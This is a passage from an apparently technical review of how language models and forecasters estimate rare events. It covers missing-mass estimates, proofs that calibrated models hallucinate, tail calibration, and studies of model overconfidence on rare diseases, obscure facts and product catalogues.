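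The estimate gives the insurer only the total probability of a surprise, about 20%, not the separate probabilities of arson, earthquakes and everything else that hasn't happened yet. Its accuracy is also guaranteed only in absolute terms, not in proportion to the probability being estimated. A bound in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 *Nature* paper, shows that a million observations are enough to bring the estimate within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth with 99% probability. This is good enough for a missing mass of 20%, but not for one of 0.01%.

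### Calibrated models and facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the missing mass to explain why language models hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. They assume that every statement in the training data is true.

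Suppose 20% of the facts in the training data appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the facts in new text would be ones the model has never seen. A calibrated model imitates this, so about 20% of its own statements are new as well. It has no way to tell which new statements are true, and there are vastly more false lunches than real ones, so nearly all of its new statements are false. With a training set of n documents, and if no unseen fact is much more probable than the rest, the result is that with at least 99% probability

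$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{share seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

More data doesn't necessarily help, because in many natural collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" in a special sense. They group together all statements that the model generates with the same probability, and call the model calibrated if each group's total probability matches how often statements from that group occur in real text. A group may contain both true and false statements.

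If the training data never mention someone's birthday, a model can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1 in 365. Those probabilities are calibrated, but if the model then picks a date at random, it will be wrong 99.7% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that a model with sensible probabilities will still produce falsehoods if it generates text by sampling from them. It doesn't show that log loss leaves models miscalibrated.

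Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compare generating text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid. In their test, half of the examples are valid and half are random errors, and the model counts as judging a text valid if it gives that text more than a certain probability. They prove that

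$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ 2\times\text{misjudgement rate}-\frac{|\text{valid texts}|}{|\text{errors}|}-\delta.$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that one probability. It equals the size of the slope of the log loss as we scale up every probability above the cutoff by a common factor. If δ were large, this rescaling would be an easy way to lower the loss, and a well-trained network shouldn't have such easy improvements left.

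For arbitrary facts, the error rate is again at least about the share of training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once. If this share is 20% for birthdays, there are 100 million training examples and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the bound is nearly tight.

The proofs are in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. If the training data don't contain the answer to a question, the trained model would be the same whatever the answer was, so we can treat the right answer as if it were drawn at random after training. Any rule for judging answers to such questions is then wrong half the time on average. The nearly optimal model memorises every answer in its training data. On other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks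 among the possible answers with equal probability. A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated, because real text doesn't respond to every question that way.

Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, look at how much probability a model puts on statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, any model that puts some probability on such statements will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Conversely, a model that hallucinates must put some probability on them, since the training data contain no falsehoods.

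The simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) agree with the theory. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

The theorems' relevance to rare, high-stakes outcomes depends on whether anything in the data helps to tell an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood. The theorems assume that nothing does, which is reasonable for facts such as people's birthdays or what they ate for lunch. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger, or on facts that appear several times in the data.

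The risk of a fire is closer to a general rule than to an arbitrary fact such as a person's birthday. It depends on wiring, stored materials and sprinklers, and a model can learn their effects from reading about thousands of other buildings, even if it has never read about this one. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect a bad estimate here. They would apply if the risk depended on an arbitrary detail that appears in a single report, such as which batch of a chemical a supplier contaminated.

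### Why scores can't pin down the tail

High-stakes forecasts often cover how bad an event will be as well as whether it will happen. Such a forecast is a probability distribution, for example over the damage from a fire, and the important part is its tail, which contains the extreme outcomes. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible one.

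Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more probable under H. Mix them by giving H a small weight λ:

$$M=(1-\lambda)G+\lambda H.$$

However small λ is, H eventually dominates the tail of M. But if outcomes really followed M, then no forecast could beat M, and in particular G could not. With S(P,Q) again standing for the expected penalty of forecast P when outcomes follow Q, this means

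$$(1-\lambda)S(M,G)+\lambda S(M,H)\ \le\ (1-\lambda)S(G,G)+\lambda S(G,H).$$

Since S(M,H) is at least S(H,H), rearranging gives

$$S(M,G)-S(G,G)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\bigl(S(G,H)-S(H,H)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side goes to zero with λ, so M scores almost as well as the truth.

Suppose the damage from a fire follows an exponential distribution with an average of $1 million. The chance of damage above $30 million is then about 1 in 10 trillion. Now suppose a model mixes this distribution with another, H, which has a weight of 1 in 10,000 and puts the chance of damage above x million dollars at 1/(1 + x)². The mixture puts the chance of damage above $30 million at about 1 in 10 million, which is too high by a factor of a million, but its excess log loss is at most about 0.0001 nats.

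The opposite mistake is more dangerous and raises the average log loss even less. If damage follows the mixture but a model forecasts the exponential distribution, the model understates the chance of damage above $30 million by a factor of a million, yet its excess log loss is at most 0.00002 nats per fire. It would take at least 50,000 fires, on average, to gain one nat of evidence against the model.

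Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, think people have drawn too strong a conclusion from this result. They point out that the same mixing argument works for the variance, and nobody gives up scoring rules because of that. If λ times the number of observations is small, no method can distinguish M from G using the data. They also note that forecasters usually want to know something less extreme than the limiting shape of the tail, such as the distribution of the largest rainfall in a year. Brehmer and Strokorb themselves acknowledge that high quantiles, such as the level of damage that only 1 fire in 100 exceeds, are easier to score.

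The objection is fair, and the theorem adds nothing new for a yes-or-no event with a fixed probability, where the excess loss is small but definite. For damage, casualties or financial losses, however, it means that a forecast can have a nearly perfect average score and still be wrong about the far tail by any amount. Using several scores at once doesn't solve the problem. Allen, Koh and colleagues prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2025) that any collection of scores that always separated wrong tails from the truth by a minimum distance would also contain arbitrarily large penalties, making it useless for ranking imperfect forecasts.

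### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly, using a high threshold t, such as $10 million of damage. Outcomes above t should occur as often as the forecasts imply, and their sizes should agree with what the forecasts imply for outcomes above t. For example, half of the fires that do more than $10 million of damage should exceed the median their forecasts gave for fires above that threshold.

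Formally, let Y be the outcome and F(t) the forecast probability that Y is at most t. When Y exceeds t, let $Z_t$ be the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and Y. The forecast is tail calibrated if, for every u between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{P(Z_t\le u,\ Y>t)}{E[1-F(t)]}\to u$$

as t approaches the largest possible outcome. Setting u = 1 gives the occurrence condition, since the fraction is then the actual chance of exceeding t divided by the average forecast chance.

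A forecaster can pass the usual calibration check but fail this one. In an example adapted from Allen and colleagues, a river's yearly peak is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 metre above a mark on a bridge. Each year the forecaster tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the forecaster predicts that the peak is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 metres above the mark. If it lands tails, the predicted range is from 1 metre below the mark to 1 metre above it, again with every height equally likely.

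The usual check is whether 10% of peaks fall below the forecast's 10% point, 90% below its 90% point, and so on. On heads, the 90% point is 1.8 metres, which the river never reaches, and on tails it is 0.8 metres, which the river stays below 80% of the time. On average, the river stays below the 90% point 90% of the time. The errors cancel in the same way at every other level, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated by this standard.

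But the river exceeds 0.99 metres in only 1% of years, and the forecasts put the chance at 50.5% on heads and 0.5% on tails. The average forecast is 25.5%, about 25 times the true rate, and this ratio grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1 metre. A stricter form of calibration would prevent this error by requiring outcomes to follow each stated distribution across the occasions when the forecaster issues it, but that is much harder to check.

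Allen and colleagues found a similar failure in real forecasts. They corrected 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe with two statistical methods, one using a logistic distribution and the other a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic forecasts had an average score about 1% better. But their tails were too light, and they failed tests of both occurrence and severity at 10 and 15 millimetres, levels that only about 1% and 0.5% of past measurements exceeded. The forecasts designed for extremes did much better on these tests, although they too failed the severity test at 10 millimetres. Choosing by average score would therefore have favoured the method that was worse at forecasting heavy rain.

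The occurrence condition also works for yes-or-no events, and because it uses a ratio, an error doesn't look smaller just because the event is rare. If a model puts the risk of fire at 1 in 100,000 and the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the expected calibration error is only 0.00009, but the occurrence ratio is 10. Over 100,000 warehouse-years, we would expect about 10 fires where the model forecast one, which is very strong evidence of a mistake. Over 1,000 warehouse-years, there would be a 90% chance of no fires at all, in which case the check would not detect the mistake.

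## Experiments in which the true probabilities are known

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, and we can't estimate it by counting because most sentences occur once or never. A model's log loss on real text includes both the unpredictability of the text and the excess loss from the model's mistakes, and we can't separate the two. Researchers therefore invent languages whose probabilities they can compute, or write prompts that determine the right probabilities, such as a description of the marbles in a bag.

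### A language model as the language

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained GPT-2-medium, which has about 350 million parameters, on 1.5 million sentences from web pages, then used whatever it generated as the language for other models to learn. Because GPT-2-medium gives every token a probability, they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. In this language, "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about 1 in 36 million, and "to me, the fisheries are in the midst of a global financial crisis" has a probability of about 1 in a quintillion.

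They then trained new models on a million sentences from the language and scored 500,000 fresh ones. The error on a sentence x is

$$\ln p_M(x)-\ln p_L(x),$$

where $p_M$ is the new model's probability and $p_L$ the true one. An error of −0.69 means that the model gives the sentence half the probability it should have.

The models underestimated the probabilities of most of the fresh sentences. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average error in log probability is the negative of the excess loss, and every imperfect model has a positive excess loss. The underestimates were worse for rarer sentences. Rare sentences tend to be long, and small errors compound. A model that underestimates every token's probability by 1% underestimates the probability of a 20-token sentence by 18% and that of a 100-token sentence by 63%. Compounding explains only part of the pattern, because the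 errors on long sentences were larger than the average error per token would predict.

The missing probability went to malformed strings rather than to common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model underestimated the probability of the original sentences, but its underestimates became overestimates as the edits accumulated. It also overestimated the probability of random token strings. Log loss does little to prevent this, because a model that puts 5% of its probability on nonsense and is otherwise perfect has an excess loss of only 0.05 nats per sentence, even if it overestimates the probability of each nonsense string by an enormous factor.

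### Training sentences and fresh sentences

GPT-2-medium trained repeatedly on the same million sentences. By about the fifth pass, its error on them was close to zero for both rare and common sentences. On sentences outside the training set, the error never reached zero, and the difference in error between rare and common sentences hardly changed.

Training raises the probability of the exact sentences in the data, even the rarest. If all million are different, the loss on them is lowest when each has a probability of 1 in a million, which is a trillion times too high for the sentence about fisheries. A model can therefore reach the right probability for a rare sentence in the sample partly by memorising it. Training raises the probability of a sentence outside the sample only through what the model learns from similar ones.

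When LeBrun and colleagues trained models on 30 million sentences, drawing 500,000 new ones for each of 60 rounds, the underestimates shrank and then levelled off. GPT-2-medium's average perplexity, which is the exponential of the log loss per token, fell from 25.4 to 21.6, and GPT-2-large reached 21.3. The underestimates also remained when training started from a version of GPT-2 that had already trained on ordinary text. The plateau may be due to the models' small size or their training schedule, so it doesn't show that log loss causes the underestimates.

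The experiment was small by current standards. It used thirty million sentences of at most 128 tokens, which is less than 4 billion tokens, while the gpt oss models were trained on trillions. But the language should have been easy to learn, because a model of the same design had produced it. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that this language probably has less structure than a natural one, which could also affect the results.

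### Rare sentences and rare events

A rare sentence can describe a common kind of event. "The warehouse on Mill Lane burned down on Tuesday" is an improbable sentence no matter how common warehouse fires are.

If a model gave every sensible sentence half its true probability and gave the other half to nonsense, fires would still be exactly as common among its sensible sentences as they should be. The model would underestimate the risk of fire only if reports of fires lost a larger share of their probability than reports of uneventful days. That could happen, since rarer sentences lose more, but LeBrun and colleagues sorted sentences by probability and not by subject, so their results don't show whether it does.

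### Underestimates that come from the optimiser

The optimiser, which adjusts a model's weights, can also make the model give rare tokens too little probability. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, studied Adam, a standard optimiser for language models. At most training steps a rare token is absent, and the loss pushes its score down slightly. When the token appears, the loss pushes its score up a lot. Under plain gradient descent, these pushes balance when the probability the model gives the token equals the token's frequency.

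Adam divides each push by a running average of the size of recent pushes. That average is largest just after the token appears, so Adam shrinks the big upward push. As the average fades, Adam magnifies the small downward ones. The pushes then balance at a probability that is too low. For a simplified version of Adam and a rare token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives the ratio of the final probability to the true frequency:

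$$\rho(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}.$$

The number κ is the gap between appearances divided by the memory of the running average, both in training steps. The ratio is 0.77 at κ = 1 and 0.034 at κ = 10, and lowering the learning rate doesn't change it.

Kar trained a small language model on data from an artificial source with known probabilities. When the Adam optimizer had a short memory of past gradients, the model underestimated the probabilities of rare tokens by a typical factor of 15. With a memory 50 times as long, the factor was 1.06. With plain gradient descent, it was 1.25 because training had not finished converging. The loss function was the same in every run, so it can't explain the difference.

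Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large models. With the short memory and a batch of 4 million tokens, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about 1 in 80 million. The bias could affect many more tokens in fine-tuning, which uses smaller batches. But reports of rare disasters consist mostly of common tokens such as "fire" and "explosion", so an error in the overall frequency of rare tokens needn't distort the estimated risk of a disaster.

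### Entropy calibration

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested larger models on human text, whose true probabilities are unknown. They used a condition that a perfect model would have to meet. A model's entropy is the average of −ln p over text that it generates itself. The model is entropy calibrated if this equals its log loss on human text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y\sim\hat p}\bigl[-\ln\hat p(\hat Y)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p^*}\bigl[-\ln\hat p(Y)\bigr],$$

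where $\hat p$ is the model's distribution and $p^*$ the true one. If the two distributions are the same, both sides must be equal. The reverse doesn't hold. A model that gives every token the same probability passes the test and writes gibberish, so passing is weak evidence of accuracy, while failing proves that the model's probabilities are wrong.

Base models fail when they generate text because they have to continue their own output, whereas in training they always continue text that people wrote. If a model picks a strange token, the text so far no longer resembles its training data. Its next predictions become more spread out, which makes another strange token more likely.

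Cao and colleagues first worked this out in a simplified setting with known probabilities. The model there draws tokens at random and derails permanently as soon as it produces one that it saw only once in training. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 per token, the model has derailed by token 500 about 39% of the time. That chance is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, and more data may reduce it only slowly. When the token at rank i in order of frequency has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with α above 1, the chance after m training tokens is proportional to

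$$m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

The measured α was 1.5 for a set of programming solutions, so 1,000 times as much data cuts the chance tenfold. For a set of short stories, α was 1.11, and a tenfold cut would take roughly 10 billion times as much data.

They then tested 19 base models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' log loss on the human originals stayed flat or fell slightly from beginning to end, but the entropy of their own continuations kept rising. A model ten times as large had a calibration error only about 11% smaller on Wikipedia passages and stories, but half as large on code. These rates are close to what the simplified setting predicts, although three datasets are few for testing such a relationship.

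Developers usually keep generated text coherent by lowering the temperature, which favours the most probable tokens, or by excluding improbable tokens. Lowering the temperature reduced the entropy in these tests but raised the log loss on human text. Instruction tuning generally did the same, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Excluding improbable tokens removes nonsense, but also rare words that a person might have written next.

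Cao and colleagues describe a way to avoid this trade-off in theory. They adjust each candidate token's probability according to its future entropy, which is how unpredictable the rest of the text would become if the model chose that token. A rare word that leads to ordinary sentences then loses less probability than an equally rare one that leads to gibberish. They prove that if other models can predict future entropy accurately, the procedure makes the model nearly entropy calibrated without raising its log loss. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for each candidate token at each position, or about 206 million predictors for the gpt oss vocabulary and a text of 1,024 tokens.

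### Prompts that fix the right probabilities

Base models thus tend to spread their probability too widely. When a prompt states the odds, chat models usually concentrate it too narrowly. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) uses three kinds of unfinished text. The first describes someone drawing an item at random from a mix of two colours. If there are 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones, the next word should be "red" with a probability of about 15%. The second is a short story with the same structure, such as one about lightning striking a grove of spruce and cedar. The third asks for a whole number drawn uniformly from a short interval.

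In one experiment, 12 chat models were told to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text. When the text described 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. On the colour problems, the models' average distance from the right probabilities ranged from 0.30 to 0.55, where 0 is perfect. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour scored 0.15.

The order of the colours mattered as well. When a text listed 51 purple items and then 98 white ones, GPT-4o-mini gave "purple" a probability of 99.8%. With the colours swapped, it gave "white" 9.5%. The correct probability was 34% both times.

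Eight of the models also had base versions. On the interval problems, each base version put at least 82% of its probability on valid numbers and came closer to the correct distribution than its chat version did. The base versions gave their most likely number an average probability of 28%, close to the correct average of 23%, while the chat versions gave theirs 66%.

The colour problems are harder to interpret. Base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, since a sentence can continue in many other ways. The spread of that probability between the colours was about right, but a model that swapped 34% and 66% would have the same spread. The chat models also received instructions that the base models did not, so tuning may not account for the whole difference. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a more recent test of requests to pick a number, reports that the tuned model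 was further from uniform in all 15 usable pairs.

None of the outcomes in the study by Lovering and colleagues was very rare. The correct probability of the less common colour was never below about 9%, and each valid number in an interval had a probability of at least 10%. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option will give too little to a rare alternative, but these tests can't show whether a model would distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

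A model that always chooses the same answer can still report the probabilities correctly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose between A and B with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose A every time, and switched to B when they reversed the percentages. When asked to write out the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the average gap from the target distribution, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, was 0.52 for repeated choices and 0.03 for written distributions.

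The prompt contained the right probabilities, so the model could do well on the written version largely by copying them. Jang and colleagues also used 100 opinion-survey questions, for which the model had to estimate how people had answered. Written distributions were still more accurate than simulated individual answers, but they differed from the real responses by 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the simulated answers.

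## Tests on rarely documented facts

Tests on obscure facts measure whether models know the facts and whether their confidence falls when they don't. Only the second is about calibration. Evaluators compare a model's confidence with its accuracy because, unlike with the bag of marbles, nobody knows the right probabilities.

### Whether models know rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how a model's knowledge of a fact depends on the number of training documents about it. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To do this for thousands of questions, they ran a program that tagged the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text. The counts are rough. When they read one of the counted documents for each of 300 questions,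 33% of the documents had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information.

The open language model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that the model's lower accuracy on those questions isn't because they are harder.

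Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether seeing relevant documents in training causes a model to answer correctly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large set of web pages. They then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining data. The deletion removed about 30% of the data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

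Among BLOOM models of different sizes, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters. Extending that line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than $10^{18}$ parameters, about 6 million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of $10^{15}$ for competitive accuracy.)

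Current models recall far more. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly. The test doesn't sort questions by number of documents, so its results can't be used to check the forecast directly. But the forecast came from a line fitted to one family of models, which leaves out later improvements in data and training methods. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of the research, still concludes that larger models and datasets have helped more with common facts than with rare ones.

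Models can also look facts up. When Kandpal and colleagues used a search program to add three Wikipedia paragraphs to each question, accuracy improved most on rare facts and was no longer especially low for them. However, the search program was slightly worse at finding rare facts, and search can't find facts that nobody has written down.

### Rare diseases

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the records of 2,000 real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Each record listed findings such as seizures or short stature. For each patient, the models named the five most likely diseases and stated a confidence in each. Jiang and colleagues compared patients with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 10 people per million, to patients with less rare diseases.

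Eight small open models ranked the correct disease first for 7% to 41% of the patients with less rare diseases, but for only 0.7% to 4.6% of those with ultra-rare diseases. DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, did so for 15.8% to 22.4% of the patients with ultra-rare diseases, depending on the version and settings.

A few well-known diseases make the contrast look larger. In the full collection of records, neurofibromatosis type 1 accounts for more than a third of the less rare cases. The small models' accuracy falls by a factor of nine to 25 when every patient counts equally, but only two to six when every disease does. A disease can also be rare but well documented, so Jiang and colleagues compared diseases with similar numbers of cases in the collection, using the number of cases as a stand-in for how much people have written about each disease. The gap in accuracy remained, but there were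 too few such diseases to settle whether prevalence or documentation matters more.

The models' confidence did not fall with their accuracy. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the first diagnosis was right 40.6% of the time on the less rare diseases and 4.3% of the time on the ultra-rare ones. The expected calibration error of its stated confidence was 0.42 on the first group and 0.73 on the second. If the model was overconfident throughout, this error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence was around 80% in both groups. This is only an estimate, because the calibration analysis used a slightly different test of whether a diagnosis was right.

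That would leave only about 20% for all other diagnoses combined, but the right diagnosis was among them about 96% of the time for the patients with ultra-rare diseases.

Qwen's stated confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. On ultra-rare diseases, a randomly chosen right answer had a 90.5% chance of having higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure would score 50% and a perfect one 100%, so rescaling Qwen's stated confidence could make it much more accurate. The average log probability of its tokens scored 79% on the less rare diseases but 36% on the ultra-rare ones. A hospital that used token probabilities to decide which ultra-rare diagnoses to trust would therefore tend to favor wrong diagnoses over right ones.

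Good confidence scores can't make up for missing knowledge. If 4.3% of a model's diagnoses are right and a hospital accepts the 10% with the highest confidence scores, at most 43% of the accepted diagnoses can be right, even if every right diagnosis has a higher score than every wrong one.

The comparison also sorts patients by their true disease, which can make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Suppose 90 of 100 patients with the same symptoms have a common disease and 10 have a rare one. A doctor who always diagnoses the common disease with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated across all 100. But the doctor is wrong about all 10 with the rare disease, so the calibration error in that group is 0.9.

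Some of the rise from 0.42 to 0.73 could therefore occur in a calibrated model. Sorting can't explain all of Qwen's error, because a calibrated model that is overconfident in one group must be underconfident in another, and Qwen appears to have been overconfident in both. Sorting patients by the model's diagnosis would be a fairer test, because a doctor knows that diagnosis when deciding whether to trust it.

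### Product catalogues

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four models to recommend items from three catalogues: 62,423 films, 150,346 local businesses, and 890,874 toys and games. Each model received 30 items from a user's history, suggested ten more and gave its confidence in each. Ravikumar then checked whether each suggestion was in the catalogue.

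Depending on the model, 97.3% to 99.4% of the suggested films were in the catalogue, but only 39.0% to 50.7% of the toys were. Average confidence was between 67% and 86% for every model and catalogue, so all four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

Ravikumar also split the users by the popularity of an item from their history that the models hadn't seen. Among toy buyers, the results for two of the models were as follows.

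| Model | Popularity of the unseen item | Suggestions in the catalogue | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Higher | 52.1% | 0.342 |
| Mistral Large | Lower | 28.2% | 0.588 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Higher | 50.0% | 0.238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lower | 40.0% | 0.349 |

Average confidence was essentially the same in both groups. Confidence was also of little use for finding the false suggestions, since dropping the least confident ones changed the share that weren't in the catalogue by at most 1.65 percentage points.

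The wording of the prompt may be partly to blame. Ravikumar thinks the models rated how well each item suited the user, not whether it was in the catalogue. When the prompt explicitly mentioned the catalogue of businesses, Llama-3.3-70B's average confidence rose from 75.4% to 85.6% and Claude's fell from 67.2% to 53.0%, although both models suggested more real businesses than before. The toys were also difficult to check. The automated judge disagreed with a human on 22% of a sample, but its mistakes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the overall rates are more reliable than the individual verdicts.

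### Whether difficulty explains the overconfidence

Models may be overconfident about rare facts simply because questions about them are hard. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on difficult logic puzzles and underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

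One question set, LifeEval, varied the difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Each question gave the models a person's sex and current age, and the models guessed the age at death. They also stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues compared these probabilities with US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

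Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence changing less than accuracy as difficulty changes. From the hardest LifeEval questions to the easiest, accuracy rose by 82 percentage points and confidence by 46.

This effect fits the direction of the errors in the other two studies, including the underconfidence about films. But confidence changed even less with accuracy in those studies than in LifeEval. A straight line through the two LifeEval results gives a confidence of about 31% at an accuracy of 4.3%. Qwen's average confidence on the ultra-rare diseases was probably more than twice that. In the toy catalogue, confidence barely changed when accuracy fell.

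One possible reason is that the difficulty of a LifeEval question is obvious from the question, since guessing an age at death to within one year is harder than guessing it to within 20. But a list of symptoms doesn't show that the disease is ultra-rare. None of the three studies compares rare and common facts that the models get right equally often, so we can't tell whether rarity causes any overconfidence beyond what difficulty would cause.

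The hard–easy effect also varied a lot between models. The five reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, had an average calibration error of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

Chat models also gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their LifeEval answers, and reasoning models did so in 61%. Rounding does little harm when the probability is near 50%, but a forecaster who used only multiples of 5% could report a risk of 1 in 10,000 only as zero or as 5%, which is 500 times too high.

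### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also measures how often models answer wrongly when they could have admitted that they didn't know. It calls this the hallucination rate and defines it as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}.$$

Artificial Analysis reports that the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

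These figures measure willingness to guess, not calibration. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and the same perfectly calibrated confidence, and face 100 questions on which their best guess has a 20% chance of being right. One model answers whenever that chance is above 10%. It gets about 20 questions right and 80 wrong, and its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines a question it would get wrong. The other answers only when the chance is above 90%, so it answers none of them and its hallucination rate is 0%.

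A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8%.

Since leading language models all start with next-token training, the gap between 4% and 59% probably comes mostly from choices that developers make later. OpenAI's rate fell quickly, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Developers can apparently reduce guessing without reducing a model's knowledge.

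Test designers must choose how to score an answer of "I don't know". If a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, a model does best by always guessing. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its benchmark, the main score gave one point for a right answer, took one away for a wrong answer and gave zero for no answer. Under that rule, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A 50% threshold might suit a trivia quiz, but someone asking for a safe dose of a drug would want a much higher one. Setting the threshold too high also causes problems, and Badhe and colleagues warn that penalties for errors can teach models to avoid obscure questions altogether.

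## The same models before and after post-training

The overconfident models in the tests on rare diseases and product catalogues had all undergone post-training, so those tests can't show whether next-token training or a later stage caused the overconfidence. Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version can show which stage caused it. Nakkiran and colleagues, who argue that pretraining leaves no "easy wins" behind, ran more than 650 tests on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

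### Grouping answers by meaning

A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each string has its own probability, but all three give the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, using a second language model to extract and compare the answers. For most maths problems, a simple program compared the final results.

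If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the model's sampled confidence is 70%. For the model to be calibrated, its most common answer must be right on about 70% of the questions with that confidence.

Next-token training never scores a model on these groups, but it can still affect calibration on them. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its log loss on those questions by moving some probability away from every wording of its most probable answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that here too, perfect calibration means no such adjustment would lower the loss.

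A model that writes one token at a time has to begin the adjustment with the first token, before the answer is complete. Let g(z) be the chance that the response will end up giving the favourite answer if the next token is z. To multiply the odds of the favourite answer by c, the model must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

$$1+(c-1)\,g(z)$$

and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Going from 70% to 60% requires a c of about 0.64. If the token "Paris" settles the answer, g is 1 and its probability falls by a seventh. For "Rome", g is 0 and the probability rises by a third. The neutral opening "The" has a g of 0.7 and keeps its probability, so the correction has to come later in the sentence.

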